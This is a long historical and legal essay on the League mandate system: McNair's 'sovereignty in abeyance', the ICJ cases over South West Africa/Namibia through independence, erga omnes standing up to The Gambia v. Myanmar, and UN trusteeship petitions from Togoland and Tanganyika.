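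The court had precedents for treating a limited power this way. The Dominion's *Mandatory's Power* (1923), a Reuter report, mentions the Ionian Islands and the Transvaal Republic. Britain had restricted the sovereignty of both, but their subjects could still commit treason. The newspaper's headline simplified the decision by announcing that the court had upheld South Africa's sovereignty. The headnote to *Rex v. Christian* (1923) in the law reports refers more carefully to "internal sovereignty."

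The *Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* (1950) reproduces passages in which the judges also discussed what kind of relationship a mandate created. Chief Justice Innes wrote that "tutelage" and "mandatory" probably described a policy and were not strict legal terms. He did not think South Africa was the League's agent. Judge de Villiers wrote that South Africa held the territory as a trustee or guardian holds property, exclusively in the interests of someone else. He wanted courts to apply the principles of trusteeship "loyally" wherever they reasonably fitted.

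Wright saw no contradiction between this decision and the nationality ruling. American law could punish resident foreigners for treason, and occupying armies punished "war treason" by local people. These comparisons explain how the conviction was possible, but they do not fit a trust very well. Foreign residents usually choose to live under a government's protection, whereas the Bondelswarts had never chosen South Africa's. An occupying army does not claim to be the guardian of the people it governs. If de Villiers was right about guardianship, it is also odd that a ward could commit treason against a guardian. South Africa could have prosecuted violence as an ordinary crime without asserting a duty of allegiance.

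### South Africa "possesses sovereignty"

South Africa's government soon claimed more than its judges had. In 1926 it signed an agreement with Portugal on the border between South West Africa and Angola, whose preamble said that South Africa "possesses sovereignty" over the mandated territory. The Mandates Commission doubted that this correctly described South Africa's relationship to the territory. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Mandated Areas* (1927), on 8 March 1927 the Council noted the Commission's comment but declined to say who held sovereignty.

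That September the Council's rapporteur, Frans Beelaerts van Blokland of the Netherlands, suggested that old terms might not suit a new legal relationship. His Finnish successor, Hjalmar Procopé, was more direct in 1929, taking the statement to imply that sovereignty "in the traditional sense of the word" did not belong to the mandatory. The British foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, told Parliament that the Council had adopted this view unanimously (Hansard, 1930).

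The Council had rejected one possible holder of sovereignty without choosing another, and its wording left South Africa room to claim a less traditional kind. The Spectator made fun of the dispute but also showed why governments cared about it. When Italy called mandates "temporary" at the 1929 Assembly, Sir Granville Ryrie replied that Australia would not have accepted a temporary one. The Commission reproved Sir Donald Cameron, the governor of Tanganyika, for calling King George the territory's "sovereign" in a cable to the King.

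### McNair and sovereignty in abeyance

The League dissolved in April 1946, and South Africa argued that its mandate had ended too. It compared the mandate to a private contract under which one person acts for another, and considered the future of South West Africa a domestic matter now that there was no League to act for. The UN asked the ICJ for an advisory opinion, and McNair, by then a judge there, answered South Africa's argument in a separate opinion in July 1950.

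He thought international courts should borrow principles from private law, but not whole institutions "lock, stock and barrel." He took from trusts and guardianship the principle that the person who controls the property is not its full owner and cannot absorb it into his own.

He wrote that the doctrine of sovereignty did not apply to the new system and that sovereignty over a mandated territory was "in abeyance." If the inhabitants gained recognition as an independent state, sovereignty would "revive" and pass to that state. Until then, the mandatory's rights and duties were what mattered. The mandatory held a limited title, with only the powers it needed to carry out the mandate.

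McNair then explained that this arrangement had outlived the League because a mandate was partly a contract and partly a conveyance, a document that transfers rights over property. Duties owed to the League had ended with it, but the conveyance had given the territory a lasting status that other states could rely on. He compared this status to the demilitarization of the Åland Islands in the Baltic under a treaty of 1856. In 1920 a commission of jurists found that Sweden could insist on compliance although it had never been a party to the treaty.

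South Africa therefore could not annex the territory on its own, and former League members could still take it to court over its conduct. But McNair disagreed with the majority about annual reports. He thought the duty to send them had lapsed because the League bodies that received them no longer existed, and that transferring this duty to the UN would be "judicial legislation."

This is a good answer to South Africa, but McNair could have reached the same conclusions without saying that sovereignty was in abeyance. The ban on annexation follows from the mandatory's limited title, and the mandate's survival follows from the territory's lasting status. The sentence about abeyance mainly let him avoid naming an owner, which was sensible when South Africa wanted to own the territory.

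McNair's word "revive" is harder to explain. Germany's sovereignty had ended and would not return at independence. If the inhabitants' own earlier sovereignty returned, they had a claim to it all along, and McNair's view was close to Stoyanovsky's. If independence instead created a new sovereignty, then no sovereignty had been in abeyance during the mandate.

McNair's idea of abeyance had another gap. He assumed that a territory's inhabitants would form one new state, but in Palestine two peoples claimed statehood in the same territory. Abeyance could not determine which of them would receive sovereignty, or over what land. *JUSTICE*, a magazine published by an international association of Jewish lawyers, quotes McNair's passage in a discussion of the mandate system.

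McNair did not say who had to recognize a new state, or when. He concluded that South Africa could change South West Africa's status with the UN's consent. This was Wright's 1923 formula with the UN in place of the League Council, and it did not include the inhabitants' consent. McNair also did not return to the question he had called controversial in 1928, whether an international body could revoke a mandate that the mandatory had seriously violated.

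## The court cases over South West Africa, now Namibia

When the League dissolved in 1946, Britain, France, Belgium, Australia and New Zealand agreed to place their African and Pacific mandates under UN trusteeship. South Africa wanted to annex South West Africa instead.

Jan Smuts, who was prime minister again, put the request to the General Assembly that autumn and offered evidence of consent. Officials had toured the territory and questioned chiefs and assembled groups, but had not held a secret ballot. By their count, 208,850 Africans favored incorporation into South Africa and 33,520 opposed it, and they had not reached another 56,790. The Herero, led by Hosea Kutako, were among the opponents and wanted the UN to take over supervision.

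On 14 December 1946 the Assembly rejected annexation by 37 votes to none, with nine abstentions, and asked for a trusteeship agreement instead. It said that the territory's Africans had not reached a stage of political development at which they could give a considered opinion. Colonial powers usually made this kind of argument to stay in control, but here the Assembly used it to prevent an annexation.

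South Africa promised to keep governing in the spirit of the mandate and sent the UN one annual report. The National Party, which won power in 1948 on a platform of apartheid, stopped the reports in 1949. It also gave the territory's white voters six seats in the lower house of the South African parliament, and won all six at the first election. In November 1949 a committee of the General Assembly let Michael Scott, an Anglican priest, speak for the Herero, whereas the Mandates Commission had refused to hear Olaf Nelson of Samoa in 1928. In December the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what South Africa's obligations were.

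The court ruled on the territory six times:

| Year | Ruling | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Advisory opinion | Unanimous on the mandate's survival; 12–2 on UN supervision; 8–6 on trusteeship | The mandate continued under UN supervision, but South Africa did not have to accept trusteeship |
| 1955 | Advisory opinion | Unanimous | The General Assembly could decide on reports and petitions by a two-thirds majority |
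| 1956 | Advisory opinion | 8–5 | A UN committee could hear petitioners in person |
| 1962 | Judgment | 8–7 | Ethiopia and Liberia could bring their case |
| 1966 | Judgment | 7–7, decided by the president's casting vote | Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right to the ruling they wanted |
| 1971 | Advisory opinion | 13–2 on South Africa's presence; 11–4 on other states' duties | South Africa had to leave, and other states could not recognize its rule |

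### The advisory opinions of the 1950s

In 1950 the court rejected South Africa's argument that the mandate was like a private contract and had ended with the League. It considered the word "mandate" misleading, because the League had created an international institution for the benefit of the inhabitants and of humanity in general. South Africa's duty to govern for the inhabitants' well-being did not depend on the League's existence. The court added that South Africa's authority over the territory also came from the mandate and would have lapsed with it, so South Africa could not keep its rights under the mandate while denying its obligations.

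Supervision was a harder question, since no treaty had transferred the League Council's role to the UN. The court concluded that South Africa had to send its reports and the inhabitants' petitions to the General Assembly, because supervision was still needed and Article 80 of the Charter preserved existing rights. Arnold McNair and the Canadian judge John Read disagreed about the reports. South Africa later objected that the UN was a different kind of supervisor. AALCO, a legal advisory body of Asian and African governments, reports that Judge van Wyk, South Africa's appointee in the 1960s case, pointed out that the Charter provided no equivalent of the Mandates Commission's independent experts.

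South Africa won the third point. The Charter provides that mandated territories "may" come under trusteeship by agreement, and eight judges took this to mean that South Africa was free to refuse. Charles de Visscher of Belgium argued in dissent that South Africa at least had to negotiate in good faith. The court also held that South Africa could not change the territory's status without UN consent, which ruled out annexation.

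The 1950 opinion stated that UN supervision should not go further than the League's had, and this limit led to the next two requests for advisory opinions. The League Council had needed a unanimous vote, including the mandatory's, while the General Assembly planned to decide by a two-thirds majority. The court held in 1955 that the limit concerned the substance of supervision and that the Assembly should vote under its own rules. Hersch Lauterpacht, a British judge, added that South Africa was not bound by each recommendation, but that persistently disregarding them could eventually become illegal.

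The International Court of Justice's *Admissibility of Hearings by the Committee on South West Africa* (1956) dealt with oral petitions. The League had never formally heard petitioners, though its Council had allowed for exceptions if information was lacking. Eight judges concluded that the Council had always had the power to authorize hearings, and that the UN General Assembly therefore had it too. South Africa had caused the lack of information by sending no reports. It ignored all three of the Court's opinions, which were advisory and therefore not binding.

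### Ethiopia and Liberia go to court

A judgment between states is binding, but the UN cannot be a party to such a case. Under Article 7 of the mandate, however, South Africa had agreed that "any dispute whatever" with another League member about the mandate's provisions could go to the Permanent Court, whose role the ICJ had inherited. In June 1960 independent African states meeting in Addis Ababa decided to use this clause. Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa that November.

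They asked the court to declare that the mandate was still in force and that apartheid violated South Africa's duty to promote the inhabitants' well-being "to the utmost." They also complained about the missing reports and petitions and about alleged military bases. They did not ask for damages.

South Africa raised four preliminary objections, and the International Court of Justice rejected them all in December 1962. In one, South Africa argued that there was no real dispute because nothing it did in the territory harmed Ethiopia, Liberia or their citizens. The court answered that League members "were understood to have a legal right or interest" in how a mandatory treated the inhabitants, a passage Wellington Koo of China quoted in his 1966 dissent. The judges also reasoned that a mandatory could block the League Council with its own vote, so a lawsuit was the inhabitants' last protection.

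The arguments on the substance filled 99 public sessions in 1965. South Africa submitted ten volumes in its first written defense alone and called 14 witnesses. It argued that South West Africa contained several nations at different levels of development, and that a common voters' roll would let the Ovambo, nearly half the population, dominate everyone else. South Africa said that "separate development" would instead allow each group to advance toward self-rule in its own area. In 1964 an official commission under Fox Odendaal had proposed ten homelands for the non-white groups on about 40 percent of the land and a slightly larger area for whites, who were about one-seventh of the population. South Africa also argued that a mandatory had wide discretion and that a court could intervene only if the mandatory had acted in bad faith.

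Article 22 of the Covenant gave this argument some support, since it treated peoples differently according to their supposed stage of development. But the people separate development was meant to benefit had not chosen it. White-owned farms and mines also depended on African workers, who had no political rights where they worked.

Ethiopia and Liberia changed their approach during the case. They largely accepted South Africa's account of the facts and argued that allotting rights by race broke an international rule, whatever the government's motives. This spared them a long dispute over evidence but made their case depend on proving that the rule existed. According to Bishop's (1967) digest of the case, South Africa invited the judges to inspect the territory, and the court refused.

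### The judgment of 1966

The International Court of Justice (1966) held on 18 July that Ethiopia and Liberia had no legal right or interest in the subject of their claims. It therefore did not rule on whether South Africa had violated the mandate or whether the mandate still existed.

The judges divided every mandate into two kinds of provision. "Conduct" provisions set out how the mandatory had to treat the inhabitants and report to the League. "Special interests" provisions gave rights to individual League members or their citizens, such as equal trade in class A and B mandates. In the mandate for South West Africa, a class C territory, the only special interest was the freedom of missionaries from League countries to enter and work. On this reading, a League member might be able to sue over missionaries' rights, but not over the treatment of the territory's inhabitants, who numbered more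 than half a million.

The court considered only what the founders of the mandate system had intended around 1920. Under the texts, mandatories governed "on behalf of the League," with no mention of governing on behalf of its members too. They reported to the Council and had to satisfy it. Changing a mandate required only the Council's consent. Individual members could raise complaints in the League's Assembly, or in the Council if they sat on it, but had no separate right to "invigilate the sacred trust."

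The judges thought any other arrangement would have been unworkable. Forty or fifty states could each have demanded explanations from a mandatory and taken it to court, even when the Council was satisfied. The founders had also given mandatories a vote that could block Council decisions on their own territories. The court reasoned that the founders were unlikely to have let any single member get around that veto with a lawsuit. Since League members had no such right while the League existed, they could not have acquired it when the League dissolved.

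Ethiopia and Liberia had also relied on the sacred trust, arguing that a trust "of civilization" gave every civilized nation an interest in its performance. The court accepted that they had an interest but denied that it was legal. In its view, humanitarian considerations could inspire legal rules without being rules themselves. The sacred trust was a "moral ideal" whose only legal form in this case was the mandate system. It had "no residual juridical content" from which anyone could derive further rights.

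Another argument was that somebody had to be able to enforce the mandate, or South Africa could ignore it. The judges answered that international law had always contained obligations that no legal process could enforce, and had contained more of them in 1920. They compared the claim to an *actio popularis*, a lawsuit that any member of a community may bring in the public interest, and said international law did not recognize such a right "as it stands at present." A court could not invent a right, they held, even if nobody would otherwise be able to demand that South Africa carry out the mandate.

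The court held that the words "any dispute whatever" in Article 7 allowed it to hear a League member's claim, but that the member still had to prove a right of its own. It said its 1962 judgment had settled only the first point. The court noted that the treaties protecting minorities in Europe had expressly let members of the League Council sue on the minorities' behalf, while the trusteeship agreements for three former class C mandates in the Pacific had no such clause. The court took this as a sign that lawsuits had never been part of the protection for inhabitants.

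Some of the history supports the court. When Lloyd George described the right of appeal in January 1919, he did not mention the inhabitants. But the mandate for Tanganyika points the other way. It contained the usual clause on disputes, followed by a sentence that let members "likewise" sue on behalf of their citizens. If the usual clause covered only such interests, the extra sentence added little.

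The judges had less support for their claim that the risk of a mandatory power defying the Council had proved remote, because the Council had mostly avoided confrontation, as it did after the Bondelswarts revolt.

### Jessup and Tanaka dissent

The judges split seven to seven, and the president, Percy Spender of Australia, had the casting vote. Six of the seven judges who supported the judgment had been in the minority in 1962. Only four of the eight judges in the earlier majority were still on the case. One had died, another was ill, and two had left when their terms ended. Muhammad Zafrulla Khan of Pakistan, who had joined the court after the 1962 judgment, later said he had stayed out of the case because Spender asked him to.

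All seven judges in the minority wrote dissents, as the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 18 July 1966* (1966) records. Philip Jessup, an American, called the judgment "completely unfounded in law" in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup* (1966). He thought the 1962 decision had settled the question of legal interest, since the court's statute makes its judgments final, and he pointed out that South Africa had not relied on a lack of legal interest in its final submissions. Ethiopia and Liberia wanted a declaration of what the mandate meant, and he thought Article 7 entitled them to one without any further interest. He also quoted an earlier opinion by Gerald Fitzmaurice, a British judge in the majority, that a state seeking no compensation need only prove a breach of the trust.

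Jessup rejected some of Ethiopia and Liberia's claims. He found the charge about military bases completely without foundation, and he did not accept that a rule against racial distinctions had already become binding on all states. But he thought the court could judge whether apartheid promoted the inhabitants' well-being, and that it should do so by the standards of the contemporary international community. He treated UN resolutions condemning apartheid as evidence of those standards.

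Kotaro Tanaka of Japan dealt more directly with the majority's view of the League. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Tanaka* (Tanaka, 1966) compares a League member to a shareholder. In some countries a shareholder can sue a company's management on the company's behalf, even though the company is a separate legal person. Tanaka argued that a League member could likewise act for the League, which could not appear before the court itself. He also argued that states already had legal interests in humanitarian causes that did not affect them materially, citing the suppression of the slave trade and the Genocide Convention among other examples.

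Tanaka conceded that many states might bring repeated suits against the same mandatory, with chaotic results. He thought the court could manage this defect, and that it was no reason to bar every state from suing. He also went further than Jessup on apartheid. He wrote that a government could treat people differently when there was a good reason, but that race alone was never one, so apartheid was unjust even if South Africa meant well.

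Jessup and Tanaka had the better reading of Article 7, which refers to disputes about "the provisions" of the mandate without excluding the provisions about the inhabitants, but the majority described more accurately how the League had worked in practice. Spender objected to the dissenters' long discussions of apartheid and wrote that judges should not give opinions on matters the court had not decided. Because of his casting vote, six years of litigation produced no ruling on apartheid.

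### The General Assembly ends the mandate

The judgment caused an outcry in Africa and Asia, and many states threatened to leave the court, according to *Imperialism With an Internationalist Face*, The Nation's review of Pedersen's book on the League. AALCO published a complaint that, after so much effort and expense, the crucial questions were still unanswered. Marshall defended the judges in *Justice and the International Court*, a letter to the editor of the magazine Worldview, writing that critics were confusing correct legal procedure with making policy.

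The main Namibian liberation movement, the South West Africa People's Organization (SWAPO), announced that armed struggle was the only choice left. South African police and SWAPO fighters first clashed on 26 August 1966, five weeks after the judgment. But SWAPO had begun sending trained fighters into the territory the year before, so the judgment did not cause the war on its own.

The court had held that only the League as a body could enforce the trust. Since the UN had taken over the League's supervision, the General Assembly could act even though Ethiopia and Liberia could not. On 27 October 1966 it adopted Resolution 2145, which declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations and had disavowed the mandate. The resolution therefore ended the mandate and placed the territory under the direct responsibility of the UN. It passed by 114 votes to 2, with South Africa and Portugal voting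 against and Britain, France and Malawi abstaining.

In 1967 the Assembly created a council to run the territory until independence, and in 1968 it renamed the territory Namibia. South Africa refused to let the council in. In January 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal, and in July it asked the ICJ what this meant for other states.

### The advisory opinion of 1971

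South Africa tried to remove three judges because of their earlier work at the UN. One of them, as a diplomat, had helped draft a Security Council resolution about the trial of 37 South West Africans in Pretoria. The International Court of Justice (1971) let all three sit.

The court then held that an international body could revoke a mandate, a point McNair had called controversial in 1928. Neither the Covenant nor the mandate mentioned revocation. The court treated the mandate as a kind of treaty and reasoned that a party can normally end a treaty after a serious breach by the other side, even if the text doesn't mention that right and the state in breach doesn't consent. Its conclusion matched the second consequence Edmund Burke had drawn from the idea of a trust, that it ends when its holder abuses it.

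In 1966 the judges had considered only the intentions of 1920, but the court now held that the meaning of "sacred trust" developed with the law, and that by 1971 the trust's purpose was self-determination and independence. The court also called racial distinctions that denied fundamental rights a flagrant violation of the UN Charter.

South Africa had offered to provide more evidence that separate development served the inhabitants, and to hold a plebiscite that it and the court would supervise together. The judges found both unnecessary because laws that denied rights because of race were unlawful whatever their purpose.

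Thirteen judges concluded that South Africa had to withdraw immediately. Eleven also held that UN members must not recognize South Africa's acts in Namibia or deal with it in ways that supported its rule there. The court made an exception for acts that protected the inhabitants, so that South African officials' registrations of births, deaths and marriages would remain valid.

Fitzmaurice and André Gros of France dissented on every point. Fitzmaurice argued that the League Council could not have revoked a mandate without the mandatory's consent, and that the Assembly could not have inherited a power the Council never had. He also objected that the Assembly had found South Africa in breach without a prior court ruling. This was a fair criticism, since the ICJ had declined to make such a ruling three months before the Assembly acted. The majority replied that requiring a prior ruling would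 leave no remedy against a serious breach. This was close to the argument from necessity that the court had rejected in 1966.

Grosskopf and Dugard debated the opinion in *South West Africa And The International Court*. John Dugard, a South African scholar who opposed apartheid, defended the majority's approach as legitimate, if fairly new. Grosskopf strongly disagreed. Both had a point, because the rule on serious breach was well established, but the court had let a political body apply it and had confirmed the result five years later without hearing all of South Africa's evidence.

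South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed. The opinion had more effect inside Namibia. Nine days after the ruling, the leaders of the two largest Black Lutheran churches endorsed it in an open letter to the prime minister, John Vorster. That December, more than 13,000 contract workers began a strike against the system that controlled their jobs and movements.

### The UN Council for Namibia

The UN Council for Namibia was in theory the territory's lawful government, but it worked from New York. It issued travel documents, represented Namibia in international organizations and helped found an institute in Zambia that trained future officials.

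On 27 September 1974 the UN Council for Namibia adopted Decree No. 1, which prohibited anyone from prospecting for, mining or exporting Namibia's natural resources without the council's permission and declared concessions granted by South Africa void. The council could seize minerals taken without its consent, along with the ships that carried them, and violators might owe damages to the government of an independent Namibia.

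The decree had little effect on trade. The Rössing uranium mine, which the British company Rio Tinto controlled, opened two years later and supplied Western power stations. Western governments mostly did not accept that the council could make law for Namibia, and they did not enforce the decree. In 1987 the council sued the Dutch state and the uranium enrichment company Urenco in the Netherlands. The court had not ruled when Namibia became independent, and the new government did not pursue the case.

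### Independence in March 1990

Portugal's withdrawal from Angola in 1975 brought a government friendly to SWAPO to power across Namibia's northern border. South Africa changed its plans and began to prepare Namibia for independence under local parties it could work with. The United States, Britain, France, West Germany and Canada negotiated an alternative, with a ceasefire and elections under UN supervision, which the Security Council endorsed as Resolution 435 in September 1978. South Africa accepted this plan in principle, then held its own election that December without SWAPO. No other state recognized the resulting administration.

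The plan stalled for ten years. From 1981 the United States insisted that Cuban troops leave Angola as South Africa left Namibia, which gave South Africa a reason to wait. In 1987 and 1988 its army fought an inconclusive and expensive campaign in southern Angola, while Cuba raised its force in the country to about 50,000. South Africa also faced foreign sanctions, a debt crisis and unrest at home, and the Soviet Union wanted to end its commitments in Africa. South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement in New York on 22 December 1988 that put Resolution 435 into effect.

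The UN sent a mission in April 1989. On the day it began, SWAPO fighters crossed the border, and South African-led forces killed about 300 of them in the following days. The plan still went ahead, and SWAPO won 57 percent of the vote that November. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, with the SWAPO leader Sam Nujoma as president.

South Africa had ignored the 1971 opinion for 17 years. It left when the costs of staying had risen and it could present the Cuban withdrawal as a gain, so the court cases do not explain the timing. But the law had a large effect on what Namibia became. The 1950 opinion made annexation unlawful, and South Africa never formally made the territory a province. The 1971 opinion helped keep other governments from recognizing either the homelands or the administration elected in 1978. When South Africa was ready to leave, the UN already had a plan for the whole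 territory to vote as one country.

Without these rulings, South Africa might have absorbed the territory, and Namibians could then have gained the vote in 1994 as residents of a South African province. Sanctions and the war probably did more than the rulings to end South African rule, but the rulings had more influence on what replaced it.

### Duties owed to every state

The court began to move away from its 1966 judgment within four years. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), a dispute between Belgium and Spain over a bankrupt power company, it remarked that a state owes some obligations to the international community as a whole. Its examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination. The court said all states had a legal interest in protecting these rights. Lawyers call such obligations *erga omnes*, meaning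 "toward all."

Many lawyers read this passage as an apology for the 1966 judgment, but it did not affect the outcome of the Belgian case or explain how a state could bring a case. The ICJ can hear a case only if both sides have consented, often through a clause in a treaty. In 1991 Portugal sued Australia over an oil agreement with Indonesia, which then occupied East Timor. In 1995 the court agreed that respecting self-determination was a duty owed to all, but it refused to decide the case because it would have had to judge Indonesia, which had not consented. A trust territory could also sue for itself after independence, as Nauru did against Australia.

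The next step came in 2012, when Belgium won a case against Senegal for failing to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former dictator of Chad, for torture. The court held that every party to the UN torture convention had an interest in the others' compliance, so Belgium did not have to show that Senegal had injured it. Lawyers call duties of this kind *erga omnes partes*, because a state owes them to all the other parties to a treaty.

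The Gambia used the same idea in 2019, when it sued Myanmar under the Genocide Convention over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Myanmar objected that The Gambia, a West African country, had suffered no injury. In 2022 the court rejected this objection by 15 votes to 1.

On 19 November 2026 the court ruled that Myanmar had committed genocide. The vote was nine to six, according to Bajpai's *Standing Is Not Representation* (2026). Becker and Trapp note in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* (2026) that this was the first time the court had held a state directly responsible for committing genocide. Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment," according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026).

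The remedies in The Gambia's case against Myanmar went well beyond what Ethiopia and Liberia had requested. Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig explain in EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) that the court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. Almost no state practice supported such an order, a point Myanmar had pressed. Myanmar must restore what the victims lost, or pay compensation where that is impossible. But the court refused one of The Gambia's broadest requests, to order Myanmar to give all Rohingya citizenship.

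Under this approach, Ethiopia and Liberia would probably have had the legal interest that the court denied them in 1966. They were parties to the Covenant, and the main purpose of Article 22 was to protect the inhabitants of the mandates. They also had a clause that allowed them to take South Africa to court, and The Gambia could rely on a similar clause in the Genocide Convention. A state that wants to enforce the right of self-determination usually has no such clause.

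The Myanmar case also left open who acts for the victims. Aaditya Bajpai asks who will speak for the Rohingya when the court deals with compensation. The Gambia's delegation, as listed in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), includes members of Rohingya organizations, but only The Gambia is a party to the case.

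## Petitions and visiting missions in the African trust territories

Britain, France, Belgium and Italy signed trusteeship agreements, but not South Africa. The inhabitants of seven African trust territories could therefore write directly to the UN, ask to speak there in person and meet its inspectors at home, rights the League had not offered inhabitants of its mandates.

Petitioners wanted a remedy, such as the return of land or the release of a prisoner. More often they got only publicity.

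### From arrival to resolution

The United Nations' *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1956) let anyone petition, whether or not they lived in a trust territory. A letter or telegram was enough. Petitioners could write to the Secretary-General, give their petition to a visiting mission, or send it through the administering authority, which had to pass it on promptly. Unlike petitioners to the League, they could also challenge the trusteeship system.

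The Secretary-General circulated the petition, and the administering authority had three months to answer in writing. The Standing Committee on Petitions then examined the petition and the answer. Its six members, three from administering states and three from other states, could question a representative of the administering authority. The committee drafted a resolution for the Trusteeship Council to vote on. Finally, the Secretary-General told the petitioner the result and sent the records of the public meetings.

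The petition procedure protected administering authorities. The Council normally rejected petitions about disputes that local courts could decide. It considered petitions on general questions, such as independence, when it reviewed the territory's annual report, and did not answer them separately. Administering states held half the Council's votes, and tied proposals failed. The local authorities also received a copy of any petition given to a visiting mission.

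In 1961 the Soviet delegate said the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality," according to the 1960s volume of the United Nations' *Article 87*, a digest of the Council's practice. He said the Council often simply drew the petitioner's attention to the administering authority's observations. The Soviet Union routinely criticized colonial powers, but many of the Council's resolutions fit his description.

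Petitioners could also ask for a hearing, usually to support a written petition. The administering authority also had a say in whether to grant one. According to UN Trusteeship Council records, Albert Togney of French Cameroon asked to be heard in June 1950, and France's representative advised against it, partly because Togney claimed to speak for the territory's assembly but was not qualified to do so. Petitioners often did better before the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions. Every UN member had a seat there, so the administering states were a small minority.

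Visiting missions normally had four members, two of them from administering states. Each year the Council sent a mission to the trust territories in one of three regions, East Africa, West Africa or the Pacific, so each territory received a visit about every three years. The first mission went to Western Samoa in 1947, after Samoan leaders petitioned for self-government. When the Council discussed the mission's report that December, New Zealand's parliament already had a bill to create a Samoan legislative assembly.

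### The Ewe and the Togoland border

The border between British and French Togoland ran through the land of the Ewe. Other Ewe lived in the neighboring Gold Coast, a British colony. In August 1947 the All-Ewe Conference, which wanted to unite the Ewe, asked to send representatives to the UN.

The Trusteeship Council took up the request on 8 December, after debating for about an hour whether to save $4,000 on printing the Samoa report (UN Trusteeship Council, *Eleventh Meeting*, 1947). Sylvanus Olympio, a businessman from French Togoland, then became the first petitioner from a trust territory to address the Council. He asked for a single administration for all the Ewe.

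Britain and France replied in a joint memorandum that they would not move the border, but they offered to make it easier to cross and to set up a joint consultative commission. In its 1950 resolution *The Ewe problem*, the UN General Assembly pressed both countries to hold democratic elections to the commission and recommended that France investigate complaints from the president of the Comité de l'Unité togolaise, Olympio's party.

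The administering powers also discussed the matter in private. At a meeting in July 1951, according to US State Department records, a French official told the others that Olympio now wanted to unite the two Togolands rather than the Ewe. Both plans had opponents in Togoland. Many northerners were not Ewe and had closer ties to the northern Gold Coast. Kwame Nkrumah, the Gold Coast's leader, wanted British Togoland to join his country.

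In 1954 Britain told the UN that it could not keep governing British Togoland once the Gold Coast was independent. The UN supervised a plebiscite there on 9 May 1956. Voters could choose union with the Gold Coast or continued trusteeship apart from it, but not union with French Togoland. Turnout was 83 percent, and about 58 percent chose the Gold Coast, according to Graphic Online's *UN Trusteeship system and Western Togoland*. Non-Ewe voters in the north overwhelmingly supported union, while the mainly Ewe districts of Ho and Kpandu voted for separation. The General Assembly heard four opponents of union from the Togoland Congress party, but accepted the overall majority. The border Olympio had complained about became the border between Ghana and Togo.

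Olympio gained much more in French Togoland. In October 1956 France held its own referendum there, and voters approved local autonomy and an end to trusteeship. The General Assembly did not accept the result as sufficient. It sent a commission in 1957 and then a commissioner to supervise new elections in April 1958. Olympio's party won, and he led Togo to independence two years later.

The Assembly could insist on elections because France wanted its approval to end the trusteeship. It had no similar leverage over the border, which Britain and France could simply leave in place.

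### The Meru land case

The Meru farmed the slopes of Mount Meru in northern Tanganyika. After the Second World War, a government commission recommended rearranging land in the area. The administration decided to move the Meru out of Ngare-Nanyuki, use the land for European cattle ranches, and give Africans other land that settlers had held. The colonial secretary said that the chief agreed to the scheme but was reluctant about the removal from Ngare-Nanyuki (Hansard, 1952).

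The Meru petitioned the UN, and a visiting mission came to Tanganyika in 1951. Fenner Brockway, a British member of parliament, later said that the mission had recognized some advantages in the land transfer but had advised against eviction because Africans opposed it. He also complained that the administration had evicted the Meru while their appeal was pending (Hansard, 1952).

The evictions began in November 1951 and affected 350 families, about 3,000 people. By the following April, only 21 families had settled in the area prepared for them. Britain sent the UN its written answer to the petition on 22 December 1951. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Petition from Representatives of the Wa-Meru Tribe Concerning Tanganyika* (1952), Britain argued that the petitioners spoke at most for the people of Ngare-Nanyuki, not for the whole tribe.

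Kirilo Japhet, a Meru teacher turned medical assistant, traveled to New York with Earle Seaton, a lawyer from Bermuda. The Trusteeship Council heard the Meru case in July 1952. In its resolution, quoted in Hansard (1952), the Council first drew the petitioners' attention to Britain's observations. It regretted the removal and the use of force, and acknowledged that people had lost property. But it called the wider scheme advantageous to most Africans in the area and did not ask Britain to return the land.

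The Fourth Committee questioned Japhet and Seaton that December. New Zealand's delegate asked how the 3,000 petitioners related to the rest of the Meru, according to the UN General Assembly's *287th Meeting* (1952). The committee nevertheless invited Britain to give back the land. The full Assembly, which needed a two-thirds majority on trusteeship questions, made no such recommendation.

Japhet returned to the Trusteeship Council in July 1953. He said the Meru would not accept compensation and did not want to copy the methods of "some Africans in Kenya," where the Mau Mau revolt had begun. According to the CIA's *Meru*, he asked the Council what he should tell his people. The Council again refused to recommend returning the land.

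Only the Fourth Committee sided with the Meru, though Tanzanians sometimes remember the result differently. The Citizen's *The legacy of Japheti Kirillo and the Meru land case, politics* reports that the UN passed a resolution in the Meru's favor, which Britain ignored. The campaign didn't recover the land, but it helped build a national movement. It made Japhet well known, and he worked with leaders of the Tanganyika African Association, which in 1954 became the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), the party that led the country to independence.

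### A timetable for Tanganyika

The next visiting mission arrived in 1954. Its members were Reid of New Zealand, Eguizábal of El Salvador, Rikhi Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. The mission suggested that Tanganyika could govern itself within 20 to 25 years, perhaps sooner, and that Britain should set a timetable. Reid, the chairman, disagreed.

The British government was furious. It argued that fixed dates would unsettle the territory and that constitutional change should depend on progress there. Eirene White, a Labour member of parliament, noted in Parliament that the report had also met much criticism in Tanganyika (Hansard, 1955).

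The American government did not support its own delegate at first. In February 1955 Sears had to tell the Trusteeship Council that Washington opposed a timetable for Tanganyika, according to editors' notes to a memorandum by his colleague Benjamin Gerig. In April the Council declined to endorse the mission's timetable but recommended intermediate target dates for Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi over British and Belgian objections. This time the United States joined the majority. Sears wrote in a letter that the Council was only asking Britain to consider a course of action on what the Colonial Office treated as "the sacrosanct subject of timetables."

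Julius Nyerere, leader of the Tanganyika African National Union, spoke to the Trusteeship Council in March 1955. Tanganyika became independent in December 1961, seven years after a visiting mission caused an outcry by suggesting a timetable of 20 to 25 years.

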